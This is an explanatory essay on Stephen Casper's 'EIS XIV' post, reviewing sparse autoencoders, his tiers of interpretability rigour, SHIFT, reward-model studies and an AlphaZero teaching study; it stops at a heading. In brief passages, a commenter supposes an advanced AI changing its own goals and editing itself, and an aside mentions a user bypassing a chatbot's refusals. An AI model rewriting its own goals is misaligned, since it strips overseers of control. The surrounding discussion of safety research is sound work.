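# Stephen Casper's "EIS XIV": is mechanistic interpretability about to be practically useful?

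## What the post asks and how it judges research

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a neural network does by studying its internal parts and computations. The people who train a network can see its inputs and outputs, but the steps in between are millions or billions of arithmetic operations that nobody wrote by hand. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, describe the field's most ambitious aim as a complete specification of the network's computation. AI safety researchers have a particular reason to want this, because a model could behave well on every test its developers think of but badly on some rare input they never tried, and studying its internals might reveal the fault beforehand.

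In October 2024, Stephen Casper asked whether mechanistic interpretability was about to become useful in practice, in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, a website where AI safety researchers publish and argue. Casper was then a PhD student at MIT, working on interpretability and on adversarial inputs, which are designed to make a network fail. Harvard Kennedy School now lists him as an assistant professor of public policy. He is also a co-author of *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey led by Lee Sharkey and Bilal Chughtai.

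The post was the fourteenth in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, which Casper began on 9 February 2023 with *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I*. The twelve posts he first planned argued that there was a wide gap between interpretability research and anything engineers used. He complained that mechanistic interpretability researchers showed off their best-looking examples and studied small networks on tasks that a person could have programmed by hand. He also argued that their explanations took too much expert labour to scale to large models, and that the work had not produced tools that could compete with the ones engineers already had.

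By October 2024, Casper thought the results were getting better, and several recent demonstrations had impressed him. A public forecast gave a 63% chance that one popular tool would beat ordinary methods within a year, which he thought was too low.

### Sparse autoencoders and baselines

That tool was the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. Nanda (2024), in the talk *Sparse Autoencoders*, described it as a technique for working out which concepts a model's activations represent. Activations are the numbers a network computes while it processes an input. A researcher learns little from reading them one at a time, because a single number often plays a part in many unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them.

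An SAE is a second, smaller network that tries to undo the overlap. Its encoder takes the activations, a list of numbers *x*, and computes a strength for each of a large number of latents, the items in a learned dictionary. It sets any negative strength to zero. Its decoder then multiplies each latent's strength by that latent's own direction and adds up the results, which gives a reconstruction *x̂*. In symbols,

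*f* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ),  *x̂* = *W*_d *f* + *b*_d,

where *f* holds the strengths, ReLU is the step that turns negatives into zero, and the *W*s and *b*s are numbers that training adjusts. Training lowers the loss

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ|*f*ᵢ|,

which is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength of the latents. The constant λ sets how heavily the penalty weighs. (Some newer designs drop the penalty and simply cap the number of latents that may be active at once.)

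Suppose the activations are only the pair (3, 4), and the dictionary has three latents with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE could use the first two latents at strengths 3 and 4. This reconstructs the pair exactly, but with λ at 0.5 the penalty is 0.5 × 7, so the loss is 3.5. Or it could use the third latent alone at strength 4.8. The reconstruction is then (2.88, 3.84), which has a squared error of 0.04. The penalty is 2.4, so the loss is 2.44. Training therefore pushes the SAE towards the single latent. A researcher then looks at the texts on which that latent is active, and labels the latent if the texts have something in common.

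The loss does not refer to human concepts or to any practical task, so an SAE can reach a low loss and still be useless. Its usefulness needs a separate test, and that test needs a baseline, which is the ordinary method for a task, against which a researcher compares a new one. Casper's sequence illustrates this with feature visualisation, a technique that generates an artificial image to excite a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. The images are striking, but when Borowski and colleagues (2020) had people predict how a neuron would respond, plain examples from the dataset that excited the same neuron helped them more than the images did. Looking at the images alone would not have revealed this. Casper accepted that feature visualisation may still add something when used alongside dataset examples.

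### The five tiers

Casper sorts interpretability research aimed at safety into five tiers of rigour. The following invented example shows what each tier adds. A company's chat assistant flatters its users and praises their bad business plans. A researcher trains an SAE on the assistant's activations and notices that latent 812 is active during many of the flattering replies.

If the researcher reads twenty of those replies and asserts that latent 812 causes the flattery, the work is in tier 1, pontification. Casper grants that science requires asserting hypotheses, but he objects to stopping there, which he thought interpretability researchers did rather often.

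Tier 2, basic science, requires a prediction that could fail. The researcher predicts that in 200 new conversations, latent 812 will be active before flattering replies and inactive before frank ones, and the prediction holds. The company has learned something true about its assistant, but the assistant flatters as much as before.

Next, the researcher switches latent 812 off and the flattery stops. But this happens in a small model trained to flatter on cue, or on a few prompts chosen because the intervention works on them. Casper puts such work in tier 3, which covers toy and "streetlight" demonstrations. The term "streetlight" comes from the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see better there. The type of task is now useful, but solving this instance of it has no practical use.

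For tier 4, useful engineering, the researcher has to fix the real assistant's flattery, which nobody planted, and compare the fix with alternatives such as fine-tuning the assistant on frank replies or adding an instruction not to flatter. Casper judged that research had barely entered this tier, through one study of a chess program.

Tier 5 is net safety benefit. The researcher would need convincing evidence that the tool does more to reduce risk than to make systems more capable. The SAE that located the flattery, for example, might also help the company find and turn up the latents that make its assistant persuasive. As far as Casper knew, no work had reached this tier.

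### How high the fourth bar stands

Casper gives two different definitions of tier 4. The first requires that researchers can use an interpretability tool "uniquely or competitively" for a useful task. The second requires them to show convincingly that doing the task with interpretability is "better than other ML techniques".

Suppose the company's assistant flatters in 40 of 100 test conversations. Switching off latent 812 reduces that to 10, and so does fine-tuning, for about the same money. The work is then in tier 4 by the first definition, because the SAE is competitive, but not by the second, because the SAE is no better than fine-tuning. The word "uniquely" complicates this, since a tool that does something no other method can do has nothing to be compared with. The chess study seems to have qualified in this way. Casper called it a reasonably unique way of improving experts' play,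 one that "may have been hard to achieve" otherwise, though he based this on his judgement of the alternatives rather than a direct comparison.

The rest of the post does not settle whether SAEs must beat baselines or only match them. In the forecasts Casper lists there, the SAE has to be "competitive" with appropriate baselines, but the forecasting question he praises for its ground rules required SAEs to beat them.

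The stricter reading fits the word "useful" better. Training an SAE on a large model is expensive, and an engineer who can get the same 10 conversations from fine-tuning has no reason to pay for one. But a tool that ties on one measure can still be better on another. Perhaps fine-tuning also made the assistant worse at arithmetic, or needed a thousand labelled examples of flattery where the SAE needed none. A sensible test would therefore accept a tie on the main measure if the tool had a clear advantage in cost, side effects or data. It would also consider how hard the researchers had worked on the baseline, because a carelessly tuned baseline is easy to match.

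### Why usefulness is not enough

Casper had spent most of the sequence complaining that interpretability tools did not work well enough. In October 2024 he wondered whether he should have worried more about what would happen if they did. Useful tools can help engineers build more powerful systems as well as safer ones. He wrote that unless the tools do more for safety than for power, all the work on them will have been "one big waste" from a safety perspective.

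This was a change of emphasis. When a reader raised the same worry under the first post in 2023, Casper answered that it applied to alignment research in general, and that interpretability was probably less risky than reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. He said he had fairly simple debugging in mind, not big advances. Segerie (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, took the danger of advancing capabilities more seriously.

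Casper expects the tools to favour defenders because he thinks engineers who work on a model's internal mechanisms will usually find it far easier to remove an ability than to add one. The post offers no experiment in support, but the idea is plausible, since removing an ability only requires breaking something it depends on, while adding one requires building something that works. However, interpretability research can also advance capabilities by informing the design of new models, and the difficulty of adding abilities to an existing model does not prevent this. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, report that research on induction heads, parts of a language model that help it learn from examples in its prompt, directly influenced the design of Mamba, a newer type of network.

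He also had "very limited confidence" that the companies training the largest models would use interpretability only for good. He thought outsiders would struggle to check this, because the companies disclose little and can present commercial work as safety work. Tier 5 therefore differs from the other four tiers, which a researcher can reach with an experiment on a model. It requires a net benefit, which depends on what other people later do with the tool, often in private.

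One commenter on the post replied that the benefits outweigh the risk. The commenter argued that AI will become highly capable sooner or later whatever interpretability researchers do, so what matters is whether the first superintelligent system is aligned, and aligning it would be much harder without knowing what goes on inside. The commenter could imagine an advanced AI using such tools to change its own goals and then editing itself further, but thought this unlikely. The argument that the benefits outweigh the risk has two weaknesses. Even if the capabilities are coming anyway, an earlier arrival leaves less time for safety research. The commenter also assumes that interpretability will be a real help with alignment, but the question that led Casper to write down tier 4 was whether the tools are a real help with anything.

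### The case for understanding first

Another objection is that Casper asks for results too early. A commenter on one of his 2023 posts wrote that a deep understanding of small mechanisms can be useful in ways that are hard to predict, and that many times in science, work on toy problems has led to theories that later solved real ones.

Casper, who posts there as scasper, found this "completely plausible" but a little hand-wavy. He doubted that the benefits would extend to safety in particular. He also thought that toy problems in this field differ in kind from real ones, because a person can guess how a small network does simple arithmetic and check the guess, but nobody can do that for a large model's behaviour. He wrote that toy work should at some point lead to competitive engineering, and he saw no clear trend in that direction after six years of research on circuits, the small sub-networks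 that carry out particular computations.

In a May 2023 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Casper was milder and said he would never argue that basic discoveries were useless. He wanted a better mix of basic and applied work, since most interpretability work in AI safety then aimed at basic understanding. He argued that tools would have to be ready soon if powerful systems were coming soon, and that researchers can use applications to judge whether their field is making progress, which they can't do through exploration alone.

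The best answer to Casper came from a reader at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who pointed out that a sound plan might depend on components that do not exist yet, in which case the lack of useful tools is not evidence against it. Casper thought this reasonable but knew of no such plan in writing. Another reader suggested the superposition research at the AI company Anthropic as an example, because the standard way of tracing circuits hardly worked in larger language models until somebody could separate the overlapping concepts. Researchers built SAEs to separate them. By October 2024 at least a first version existed, so it had become fair to ask what people could do with it.

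Others have since proposed tests close to tier 4. Casper had asked for "actionable insights" in *EIS II*, the second post of the sequence, and "actionable" became the slogan. For 21.8% of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, at least one reviewer marked the work as not actionable enough. Orgad and colleagues, who draw on that workshop, end with a checklist. Researchers should define a goal and an audience, propose a concrete action, carry it out themselves, and test it on large models and realistic data. The result should beat standard baselines such as prompting and fine-tuning without damaging the model's other abilities. Beating those baselines is the stricter reading of tier 4. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Actionable Interpretability* (2026), the companion to their paper, adds that curiosity-driven work remains vital. The checklist has no counterpart to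 tier 5. Orgad and colleagues count performance gains as successes along with safety gains, and one of their examples is the influence of interpretability research on Mamba.

Nanda's own team has also changed course. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he describes giving up on reverse-engineering whole models to work on problems where the team can measure progress. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that a team cannot pursue both understanding and measured performance, because pursuing the metric crowds out understanding. The objection has some merit, because a team whose only target is less flattery may well reach it by fine-tuning the assistant, without learning why the assistant flattered users.

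## The demonstrations Casper examined

Casper thought most of the work he discussed in October 2024 was high in tier 3. He put one study, of the chess program AlphaZero, at the bottom of tier 4, but declined to put a new fine-tuning method there. All the work dates from 2023 and 2024, and other researchers have since re-examined some of it.

### Removing gender from a job classifier

Casper expected to find holes in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), but after reading it he thought it could pull the field in a very good direction. Marks and colleagues tried to repair a classifier that had learned the wrong thing. They trained it only on male professors and female nurses from Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labeled by job and gender. A classifier can get all of these right from gender alone, and the labels don't indicate that it should use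 profession instead.

The classifier was a linear probe, which predicts a property from a model's activations, in this case those of Pythia-70M, a small language model with 70 million parameters. Marks and colleagues then tested the probe on equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. Its answers matched the person's profession 61.9% of the time and their gender 87.4% of the time, so it had mostly learned gender.

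Their repair method, SHIFT, starts by finding the latents that the probe relies on. For each latent *a* in the SAEs they had trained on the model, they estimated

effect of *a* = *m*(*x* with *a* set to 0) − *m*(*x*),

where *x* is a biography and *m* is the probe's error, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label. A large positive effect means that the probe does worse without the latent. Running the model again for every latent would take too long, so they estimated the effects from gradients, which measure how the error responds to small changes. This left 67 latents that mattered.

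The researchers inspected each of the 67 latents by hand. For each one, they read the passages on which it was most active and checked which words became more or less likely when they switched it off. They judged 55 to be irrelevant to a person's profession, such as latents that promote female-associated language in biographies of women. They set those 55 to zero and tested the probe again. As an optional last step, they retrained the probe on the same biased biographies with those latents still off.

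| Method | Profession correct (%) | Answer matches gender (%) | Profession correct, worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original probe | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Probe trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

A probe that ignores gender should match it about half the time, so SHIFT removed nearly all of the bias. After retraining, the probe predicted profession as well as one trained on balanced data. The baseline, concept bottleneck probing, did less well. It gives the probe only a measure of how closely a text matches a list of concepts. Marks and colleagues also tried SHIFT with individual neurons instead of latents, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of the neurons.

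Casper put the work in tier 3 because the model was small and the gender bias was already known. He liked that SHIFT needed no labels that separate gender from profession, which resembles real testing, where people may not know in advance what they are looking for. He had some connection to the work, since Marks and colleagues thank him for discussing ideas that led to the experiment.

### Deleting the words instead

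In 2025 other researchers found a much simpler fix. They deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biased biographies and trained a probe on the remaining text. A probe on layer 1 of Pythia-70M got 93.7% of professions right overall and 89.2% in the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining.

They hardly needed a language model. In one run with a different model, they trained a probe on the embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that represent words before the model computes anything. After the deletion, this probe reached 92.7%, compared with 89% for a probe trained on unbiased data.

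The same researchers checked which latents were responsible for SHIFT's results. Ten of the 55 came from the embedding layer, where a latent can detect little more than particular words. Switching off only those ten gave an accuracy of 85.6%, close to the 88.5% from switching off all 55. Switching off only the other 45 gave 84% overall but 58.5% in the worst group, compared with 72.3% in the worst group when only the ten were switched off.

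Word deletion did worse on layer 4, where Marks and colleagues had put their probe, reaching 86.5%. An engineer with only the biased biographies would have had no test scores showing that layer 1 was better. But deleting a list of words takes almost no effort, while SHIFT requires SAEs for the whole model.

Samuel Marks accepted the main criticism. He replied that an experiment like this can show whether a method works as intended and whether it beats the alternatives. SHIFT worked as intended. Switching off the latents might have left enough information about gender for the probe to relearn the same bias, but this did not happen. However, SHIFT did not beat the alternatives on this task.

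Marks was wary of defending SHIFT by arguing that word deletion would fail on a harder task, where no list of words gives the bias away, because SHIFT might fail there too. In a March 2025 post, *downstream applications as validation of interpretability*, he worried that SHIFT was only "fancy token deletion" (a token is a word or part of one). He said he would keep worrying until someone found a task where deletion fails and SHIFT succeeds. He considered the results without the embedding latents only very weak evidence that SHIFT would work more generally.

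Marks did point out one advantage of SHIFT. It can expose a bias nobody had noticed, whereas a person deleting words has to know which words to delete. Casper had praised the paper for much the same reason, but the experiment did not test this advantage. The people judging the latents had built the training data around gender, so they knew what to look for. Anyone who read a few dozen of the biographies would also have noticed that all the nurses were women. A better test would hide the bias from the person inspecting the latents and give someone else the same amount of time with the raw data.

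### Golden Gate Claude and reward models

In May 2024 Anthropic briefly let the public talk to a version of its chatbot Claude in which the company had amplified a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge. The chatbot brought up the bridge in conversations on all sorts of subjects. Casper called this an impressive feat of streetlight model editing. The steering clearly worked, but Anthropic could choose whichever latent gave a striking result, and a written instruction to keep mentioning the bridge would probably have done much the same. Casper wished Anthropic had instead tried unlearning, which means making a model lose some knowledge or ability. Comparing the SAE with established unlearning methods would have shown whether it helped.

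In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, Smith and Brinkmann (2024) worked on something closer to a practical problem. They studied a reward model with about 7 billion parameters. A reward model is a network that predicts which of two answers people will prefer. Developers use reward models to train chatbots, so a chatbot can pick up a reward model's mistakes. Smith and Brinkmann trained SAEs on six of the model's layers and looked for the latents that changed its scores most.

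Many of these latents were superficial. Web addresses and the words "I don't know" lowered an answer's score, while telling users they were right raised it. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a statement that Paris is the capital of France also raised the score.

Smith and Brinkmann did not run a baseline but listed one as future work. A commenter asked whether the SAEs were any better than reading the highly scored answers, guessing what they had in common and testing the guess, which the commenter said AI companies already do. Smith replied that SAEs also show which other latents change when someone edits an answer to test a guess. Another commenter searched the human preference data for web addresses, a check that could have revealed that fault without an SAE. Only the rejected answer contained one in 940 cases, and only the preferred answer did in 199.

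Later researchers have tried to correct such faults as well as find them. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a reward model that has a built-in SAE and outperformed conventional reward models. Liu (2026), in *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, used SAEs to reduce wrong preferences on tests of harmlessness and hallucination, without retraining the reward model.

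Casper also mentions Arditi and colleagues' fairly clean method for controlling whether a model refuses requests. Yu and colleagues then used the method in training but did not outperform an existing technique.

### The case Casper turned down

Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, had argued to Casper that representation fine-tuning might already be an example of tier 4. Ordinary fine-tuning changes a model's weights, the stored numbers that determine how it computes. Representation fine-tuning leaves the weights alone and learns a small correction to the activations. In the notation of *HEFT* (2025), a later paper on fine-tuning, the best-known version replaces the activations *h* with

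*h* + *R*ᵀ(*W**R**h* + *b* − *R**h*).

Here *R* picks out a few directions in the activations, and *Rh* is the list of current values along them. The target values are *WRh* + *b*. The bracket is the difference between the target and current values, and *R*ᵀ turns it back into a change in the full activations. For example, if *R* picks out one direction, and the current value along it is 2 and the target is 5, the method adds 3 in that direction and leaves everything else unchanged. Training adjusts only *R*, *W* and *b*.

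Wu and colleagues (2024), in *ReFT*, found this method 15 to 65 times as efficient as LoRA, a standard way of fine-tuning models with fewer resources. The method also set new records for methods of this kind on commonsense reasoning, instruction following and language understanding. Nothing else on Casper's list had beaten strong baselines on ordinary tasks like these.

The idea for the method came from interpretability experiments in which researchers swap activations between two runs of a model to see what changes. Casper found Potts's point really useful but was not convinced, because interpretability had mostly served as inspiration for the method. Training finds the directions, so users do not need to know what any of them mean.

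Casper's definition of tier 4 does not mention this requirement. He was asking for the insight itself to produce the result, which seems reasonable if the aim is to learn whether understanding a model helps anyone fix it. Otherwise, any tool whose inventors got an idea from interpretability could count as a success for the field. One of the method's developers took a similar view in the talk *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up*, describing this kind of work as prediction and control, and not really the core idea of mechanistic interpretability.

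Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, argues that sceptics define the field too narrowly if they leave out the step from analysis to improvement. That is a good reply to someone who thinks interpretability research has been a waste of money, since inspiration is a real benefit. It does less to show that the tools are useful for safety, where Potts admits he has no success story. His example is the extreme flattery of OpenAI's GPT-4o. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by improving the training and the system prompt, without any mechanistic analysis as far as the public knows.

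### Teaching grandmasters from AlphaZero

Casper thought *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) might be the most impressive interpretability research anyone had done. The paper studies AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human. The researchers looked inside AlphaZero for ideas that human players lacked and tried to teach them to grandmasters. They did not use SAEs.

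AlphaZero combines a neural network that judges positions with a search that tries out possible continuations. The search prefers some lines of play to others, and Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept could explain the preference. They represented the concept as a direction *v* in the network's activations, and looked for the *v* with the smallest ‖*v*‖₁ such that

*v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻  for every step *t*.

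Here *z*ₜ⁺ is the activations *t* moves into the preferred line, and *z*ₜ⁻ is those *t* moves into a rejected line. The inequality requires the concept to be at least as strong in the preferred line as in the rejected one at every step. A *v* of all zeros would also satisfy this, so the calculation has to exclude it somehow. ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of *v*'s entries, and keeping it small pushes most of them to zero. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. Schut and colleagues used several rejected lines for each concept to make it less likely that *v* would fit by chance.

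To favour advanced ideas, they only used positions where two versions of AlphaZero of different strengths disagreed about the best move. They then filtered the candidates in two ways:

- **Teachability.** They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the full version's move in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. Training on random positions from AlphaZero's games helped it much less. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.
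- **Novelty.** They tried to reconstruct each *v* from the activations that AlphaZero's own games produce, and again from those that human games produce. They kept it only if AlphaZero's games gave the better reconstruction. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

The four pupils were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's lines of play, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated.

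In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king's position, then retreated it to that same square. The weakness allowed a queen sacrifice a few moves later. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

All four players improved. Casper could only have seen the percentages in the 2023 version, but Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, give the counts:

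| Player | Solved before the lesson | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The players did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which measures how much that average might vary by chance. This looks too small, because gains and losses of whole puzzles in those proportions imply a standard error of at least about 0.3. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions need a larger one.

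The study had no control group, so it did not beat a baseline, and its place in tier 4 depends on it seeming unique. But grandmasters already train with chess engines, and in 2019 Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan published a book of lessons they learned by studying AlphaZero's games.

The grandmasters saw positions and good moves, but not *v* or an explanation of it, so the interpretability work contributed the choice of positions. To test whether that choice mattered, a control group could have studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, also with AlphaZero's lines. If the control group had improved just as much, the choice would have made no difference. The players might have improved simply because they got used to looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility in 2025, though they think players this strong are less susceptible to it. The early version of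 AlphaZero did learn more from the chosen positions than from random ones, which is some reason to expect the same of people.

The study also measured only how often players chose AlphaZero's move in the puzzles. AlphaZero is so strong that agreeing with it more often probably means playing better, but the study did not track how the players did in real games.

Casper judged this study less strictly than representation fine-tuning. He rejected the fine-tuning method because the insight did not itself produce the result, but the chess study had no control group, so nobody knows whether the insight produced the result there either. The study has a reasonable claim to tier 4 on the looser reading of Casper's definition, but not on the stricter one.

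### What a demonstration can establish

A demonstration can show that something is possible. Schut and colleagues showed that researchers can use a chess program's activations to pick out lessons that grandmasters seem to learn from. Marks and colleagues showed that a person can remove a bias by reading and switching off latents, which is still true even though there is now an easier way.

Marks argues that even toy demonstrations are valuable because they help separate real insights from illusions. His example is saliency maps, which are supposed to show which parts of an image a network relied on. The maps looked just as convincing for an untrained network with random weights as for a trained one. An illusory insight like this should fail when someone tries to use it to solve a problem.

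Showing that a method is the best way to do something is much harder, because it depends on all the other methods people could have used. Marks and colleagues compared SHIFT with the only reasonable baseline they could think of, but missed word deletion. Their rules also excluded the obvious solution of collecting or generating some biographies of male nurses and female professors. Marks says that SHIFT would "most certainly not" beat that. He still recommends what he calls fair fights, in which every method has the same resources, because they are enough to show that an insight is real. He considers them somewhat similar to Casper's tier 3, and tests that allow any solution closer to tier 4.

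In a follow-up post, *principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, Marks argued that standard methods are better for problems that people can easily detect from a model's behaviour. If so, interpretability has its best chance of reaching tier 4 on faults that ordinary testing misses. Of the demonstrations Casper examined, SHIFT came closest to addressing such a fault, because a probe that relied on gender could look perfect on the biased biographies.

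## The forecasts and how they turned out

On 5 May 2024, Casper listed ten things that Anthropic's next SAE paper might do and gave each a probability. A question on the betting site Manifold, *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, reproduces his wording. In the paper, which came out on 21 May, Anthropic trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then its medium-sized commercial model.

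Casper expected the first three items because interpretability researchers had already done similar things elsewhere, but he did not think achieving them could show that SAEs were competitive with other techniques. The other seven were closer to practical uses, and he thought each was unlikely.

After the paper came out, he scored it. For each thing he had given a probability *p*, the paper gained 1 − *p* points if it did it and lost *p* points if it didn't.

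| What the paper might do | Chance (%) | Done? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have people judge whether latents look coherent | 99 | Yes | +0.01 |
| Turn hand-picked latents up or down | 95 | Yes | +0.05 |
| Show a hand-picked example of a useful type of task | 80 | Yes | +0.20 |
| Find and fix a harmful behaviour present in the SAE's training data | 25 | No | −0.25 |
| Fine-tune a model through its latents and beat methods such as LoRA | 20 | No | −0.20 |
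| Block abilities that the SAE's training data never exercised | 20 | No | −0.20 |
| Detect anomalies without training on examples of them | 15 | No | −0.15 |
| Train a model to withstand disturbances to its latents | 10 | No | −0.10 |
| Find and fix a new fault absent from the SAE's training data | 5 | No | −0.05 |
| Make arbitrary edits, not ones chosen to suit the SAE | 5 | No | −0.05 |
| **Total** | | **3 of 10** | **−0.74** |

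An SAE might block some of a model's abilities because it may poorly reconstruct activations unlike those it trained on. For example, a chatbot might know how to make a bomb but never reveal it in the SAE's training data. If the chatbot's activations had to pass through the SAE, it might be unable to give the instructions, even to a user who had bypassed its refusals.

### What the score measures

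Every item on the probability *p* that Casper gave it costs the paper *p* points, whether or not the paper does it, and each item done adds 1 point. The total is therefore the number of items done minus the number he expected:

score = 3 − (0.99 + 0.95 + 0.80 + … + 0.05) = 3 − 3.74 = −0.74.

A negative score means that the paper did less than Casper expected, but not that he forecast badly. Someone who gave all ten items a 30% chance would have expected three successes and scored the paper at 0, without knowing which three would happen.

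The Brier score, the usual measure of a forecaster's accuracy, is the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Casper was disappointed even though his ten forecasts were very good. They score about 0.02, while the forecaster who answered 30% throughout scores 0.21.

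But his own probabilities gave him little reason to be surprised. The seven unlikely items add up to exactly one expected success, and the paper managed none. If the items were independent, the chance of that was

0.75 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.85 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.33,

or about one in three.

The score also depended on how strictly Casper judged the harmful-behaviour item. The item as he first worded it was to find and fix a harmful behaviour, and he added that the result would have to compete with screening the training data to be useful. When he marked the paper, he treated competitiveness as part of the item. Counting the item as done would have raised the score to +0.26.

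One reader asked whether the paper's steering experiments were already a practical task, since steering with latents might avoid some failures of training on human ratings. Casper replied that the experiments were good, but that Anthropic had not started with a fixed set of edits and then tried to make them with an SAE, and had not compared the SAE with other ways of editing a model. He admitted that a fair comparison would be hard, because training an SAE takes a lot of computing before it can make any edits.

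### The safety-washing charge

Casper assessed the paper in *EIS XIII* (2024), published the day it came out. He called it "full of brilliant experiments and interesting insights", but he was beginning to suspect Anthropic of safety washing, which means presenting work as safety research to win approval. He complained that Anthropic made sweeping statements such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models", left out earlier research on interpretability illusions, and did not submit its work to peer review. He also objected that its employees promoted each new paper heavily and that the company still had not shown that its methods could compete on a practical task.

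Casper also thought the publicity was misleading policymakers. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had told the UK Parliament and President Biden that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem, the difficulty of knowing why a model reaches its conclusions. Casper wrote that Anthropic's presentation of its work seemed to have led to this claim.

Several readers thought this was unfair to Anthropic. One pointed out that the company had been open about the limits of its work. The paper said it was unclear whether its measures captured what the researchers cared about, and Chris Olah, who worked on the research, told the *New York Times* that many other challenges remained. Another reader said that Andreessen Horowitz had lied. A third said that John Carmack and Martin Casado, who were both connected with the letter to Biden, later admitted that the claim was false, and that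 Carmack said he had not proofread the letter.

Casper accepted that these points were "basically fair", but thought statements like Anthropic's still contributed to the misconception. The people who made the false claim are mainly responsible for it. The new paper cannot have caused the letters, which were written before it came out. Anthropic's earlier publicity might have encouraged them, but nobody in the discussion showed that it did.

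Another reader defended the research itself, because nobody had known whether SAEs would work on a model as large as Sonnet. They might have worked worse, because larger models required changes to the method, or better, because a larger model might have to overlap fewer concepts. Outside researchers could not run this experiment, though they could run many of the ones Casper wanted. The reader said they would be more inclined to agree with Casper if Anthropic made no significant progress over the next year in testing the robustness of its method.

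Other readers shared Casper's doubts. One noted that Anthropic had barely compared SAEs with other methods and had not checked whether changing the latents for flattery improved results on standard tests of flattery. This reader also found texts that only weakly activated a latent for the danger of advanced AI even though they were plainly about that danger, including a passage about machines programmed to destroy all technology but their own. An alarm based on such a latent would have to go off at almost any activation to catch these texts, and it could still miss others that don't activate the latent at all. However, the reader picked the passage by hand and did not measure how often clear cases activated the latent only weakly.

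These criticisms support Casper's view that the paper had not shown SAEs to be useful. They are weaker evidence of safety washing, because a sincere team could have left out the same comparisons to test first whether the method worked on large models.

### Eight new predictions

In the October 2024 post, Casper made a new list of forecasts and included a baseline condition in every item. He said he would have given much higher probabilities without it. The same probabilities applied to the next SAE paper from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, and other kinds of dictionary learning would also count. The May column gives his earlier probability for the closest item.

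| Task for the SAE | May (%) | October (%) | Must compete with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find and fix a harmful behaviour present in its training data | 25 | 60 | Fine-tuning and unlearning |
| Find new inputs that make the model misbehave | – | 20 | Standard attack methods |
| Detect anomalies | 15 | 20 | Statistical anomaly detection |
| Find and fix a harmful behaviour absent from its training data | 5 | 15 | Fine-tuning and unlearning |
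| Fine-tune the model through a few latents | 20 | 15 | Other low-cost fine-tuning |
| Make arbitrary edits to the model | 5 | 15 | Fine-tuning and model editing |
| Attack the model through its latents, or train it to resist such attacks | 10 | 10 | Similar methods without an SAE |
| Prevent harmful behaviours absent from its training data | 20 | 10 | Compressing the model |

The big change is in the first row. In May, Casper gave a 25% chance that Anthropic would fix a harmful behaviour this way, and doubted that the fix would compete with screening the data. Five months later, he gave a 60% chance to a fix that could compete with fine-tuning and unlearning. He does not explain the increase, but he mentions often hearing of people working on engineering uses of interpretability, and he inferred that a Google DeepMind team was trying to beat baselines with SAEs.

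The list implies at least a 60% chance that the next paper would succeed at something, because the first item alone has that chance. If the eight items were independent, the chance of at least one success would be

1 − 0.4 × 0.8² × 0.85³ × 0.9² ≈ 0.87.

The items are probably not independent, since an SAE good enough for one task is more likely to be good enough for another. If successes tend to occur together, the chance of at least one is between 60% and 87%.

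### Shah's objection

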